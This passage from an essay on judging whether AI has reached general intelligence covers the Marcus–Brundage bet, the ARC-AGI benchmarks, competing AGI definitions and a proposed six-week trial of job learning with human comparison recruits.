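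Judges could reasonably disagree about whether the Navier–Stokes proof meets the requirement for a scientific discovery. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt, whose objections had led to the clarification about proofs, conceded a separate bet in August 2026 about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. The Navier–Stokes proof answers a famous question and goes far beyond what that bet required. But Marcus and Brundage also require a discovery to be "paradigm-shifting", and a proof can settle a question without changing how anyone thinks about the field.

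Requiring eight passes out of ten makes the test harder than it looks, because a system must then succeed with at least one of the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. A reader commented under the bet that few people could do any of these. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must pass all eight remaining tasks, including the bug-free code. A pass would therefore be impressive, but a failure would show very little about whether AI has the breadth of an ordinary person. The test also doesn't require a system to learn something and still know it a month later, which ordinary people do all the time.

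### Why ARC is turning to invention

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is meant to test what its makers call the "invention gap". Its tasks should require new ideas as well as the use of known ones. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, by contrast, the player has to discover rules and a goal that a designer has already chosen.

When the foundation announced its 2026 results, it explained the change by saying AI had shown it could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had stated them formally. It pointed to Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and said those proofs drew on the same goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration as ARC-AGI-3. If that is right, we would learn little from more puzzles with a hidden rule. People still chose both problems, and the next test is meant to show whether AI can come up with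 something nobody has asked for.

This also fits how the foundation has always worked. ARC Prize (2025) looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and said that AGI will have arrived when no such tasks remain. Under this definition the search has no clear end, because failing to find another task may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. Legg's proposal is better in this respect because it limits the search for failures to a month or two.

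Scoring invention will also be difficult. Software can check whether a player has finished a level, but not whether an idea is new and worth having. If the test required important discoveries, most people would fail it. It could instead ask for small inventions that most adults can manage, such as making up a game for three bored children with one ball. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, note that the foundation has released no official material for ARC-AGI-4, so it is too early to tell which kind of invention the test will require.

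ARC Prize has also written that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". The claim about discovery is out of date now that AI has produced major proofs. ARC-AGI-4 would test the claim about innovation.

### Why a pass doesn't end the argument

ARC's history shows that beating a benchmark may not settle the question. The Decoder says the earlier puzzles seemed almost insurmountable for years. Late in 2025, a company named Poetiq beat previous results with a program that had a language model write code for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. When somebody objected that this might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver was specialised but that the larger system behind it was general, a claim the puzzle score couldn't test.

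Training and engineering for a particular test can raise scores a lot. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in the 2026 competition. The best commercial model had scored only about two points more a year earlier. Case and Danger got 13.33% on the public puzzles with a program that had no neural network, for a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. Frieder, whose system scored 87.22% on the leaderboard, attributes such results to many choices in design and training. These methods aren't cheating, but a score that such different programs can reach is weak evidence of general intelligence.

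Case and Danger add that the original ARC was never meant to detect AGI, only a bare minimum of reasoning about new problems. Toby Walsh similarly told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI". Marcus was impressed that Astra built explicit models of the games it played, but he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and no puzzle test would show whether a machine could do all of these things.

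The hardest disagreements are about definitions. Forrester defines the first stage of AGI as a system that works in a specific domain under close supervision. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most valuable work. A model that does accounting well under an accountant's supervision meets Forrester's definition but not OpenAI's, and a better accounting score wouldn't change that. Huxiu counts four incompatible definitions, based on economic value, learning efficiency, a profile of mental abilities and the acceleration of research.

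Even people who share a definition of general intelligence can choose different pass marks. According to figures given by Huxiu, AI can do tasks of up to 12 hours alone if the required success rate is 50%, but only up to 70 minutes if it is 80%. Someone who chose the pass mark after seeing the results could therefore reach either verdict.

### What a convincing test would need

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* points out that a verdict requires both criteria for AGI and a test of whether a system meets them. Both sides should agree on the criteria and pass marks in writing before the test. Marcus and Brundage did this for their tasks, though they left a lot to the judges' discretion.

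The test should also cover one named product with a version number, including its harness, because a different harness can change the score greatly, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The developer shouldn't be able to swap in another model for a difficult task, or combine an internal model's proofs with a public model's conversation. The product may have several parts, as long as customers get all of them together.

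The tasks should be new and secret. A commercial model normally runs on its developer's computers, so the developer could see the tasks as soon as the test began. The organisers should use each task only once and finish the test before the developer can train on it. Software can also keep generating new tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, another proposal on the AGI Society's list, does this with interactive environments. It suits systems of very different speeds and abilities.

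People should do the same tasks as the system under the same conditions, unlike ARC-AGI-3's players, who had limited time and nothing to write on. If the system can search the web and keep files, people should be able to as well. The organisers should publish the tools and the full cost, including the cost of human help. Without a cost limit, a developer could pass by running thousands of attempts and choosing the best. The limit in the Marcus–Brundage bet would allow an obituary that cost $1 million to produce. That result would show that the task was possible, but not that any newspaper could afford to use the system.

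Some tasks should require several senses at once. Suppose a manager on a video call points at a shelf and says "not that one" in a worried voice. The system has to combine the gesture, the words and the tone before the manager moves on. Separate scores for vision and hearing wouldn't show whether the system can do this, because information may get lost between its parts.

Finally, the test should last weeks, because short tests can't distinguish a system that learns a job from one that starts from scratch each day. *Continual-ARC* (2026) attempts to measure how systems acquire skills over a working lifetime. Long trials can also reveal poor judgement that a single task wouldn't. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI that fell behind on its rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

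### A six-week trial

The following design would meet these conditions. It leaves out physical work and lets both the system and the people keep notes. It therefore tests whether the system uses what it has learned, wherever that is stored.

| Part | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday abilities | The system does hidden tasks of ten kinds that nearly all adults can do, many with live sound and video | At or above the fifth percentile of a representative group of adults on every kind |
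| New jobs | It spends six weeks learning each of 20 jobs, drawn at random from all those that need little physical work | Supervisors would keep it on in at least 16 |
| Lasting learning | In week six, unannounced tasks depend on things it was taught once in week one, and it repeats the everyday tasks | At least 90% of the human recruits' average score, with no clear loss on the everyday tasks |
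| Search for failures | Independent experts get two months to find a mental task that people can typically do and the system can't | They find none |

The fifth percentile is a reasonable mark because a person has to reach it on all ten kinds of task. If scores on them were unrelated, only about 60% of adults would do so (0.95¹⁰). The real share would be higher because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at the others, but a mark at the median would still exclude most people.

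The test needs many jobs because success at one would be almost no evidence of success at the rest. If a system passes 16 of 20 jobs drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that it could learn at least about 60% of the jobs on the list, which is enough for "most". The mark is also fair to a good system, since one that could learn 90% of the jobs would reach that mark about 96% of the time. Copies of the system could do the 20 jobs at the same time, but each copy would have to learn its own job without help from the developer.

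For comparison, ten human recruits would start each job alongside the system. Supervisors would judge everyone by the same written criteria, assess written work without knowing who did it, and record how much help each worker needed. The system would fail a job if it needed more help than the recruits usually did. Paying the 200 recruits $1,000 a week each would cost $1.2 million in total, which is very little compared with what AI companies spend on training models.

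A system that passed every part would meet the definition based on breadth alone, as today's models already do. Passing would also show, about as well as any practical test could, that the system meets Legg's definition of minimal AGI. It would be strong but not quite sufficient evidence that the system meets the definition Chen and colleagues start from, which requires "almost all" cognitive tasks. If "almost all" means 90%, the system would have to pass all of 29 randomly drawn jobs to give the same level of confidence.

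The trial would have to change to test stricter definitions. Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, so testing for their Competent level would require comparing the system with experienced staff instead of recruits. OpenAI's charter would require the system to outperform those staff in jobs that make up most of the economy's value, possibly including physical jobs. A perfect score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition would still require a separate test of all ten of their domains at the level of a well-educated adult. Recording how much teaching the system needed would provide useful data on Chollet's definition, but that definition has no pass mark.

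Some people would remain unconvinced for reasons the trial doesn't address. Adding the coffee test would partly satisfy Spiegel, who thinks general intelligence must include solving physical problems. It wouldn't satisfy Maudlin, who thinks how a system was made matters as well as what it does.
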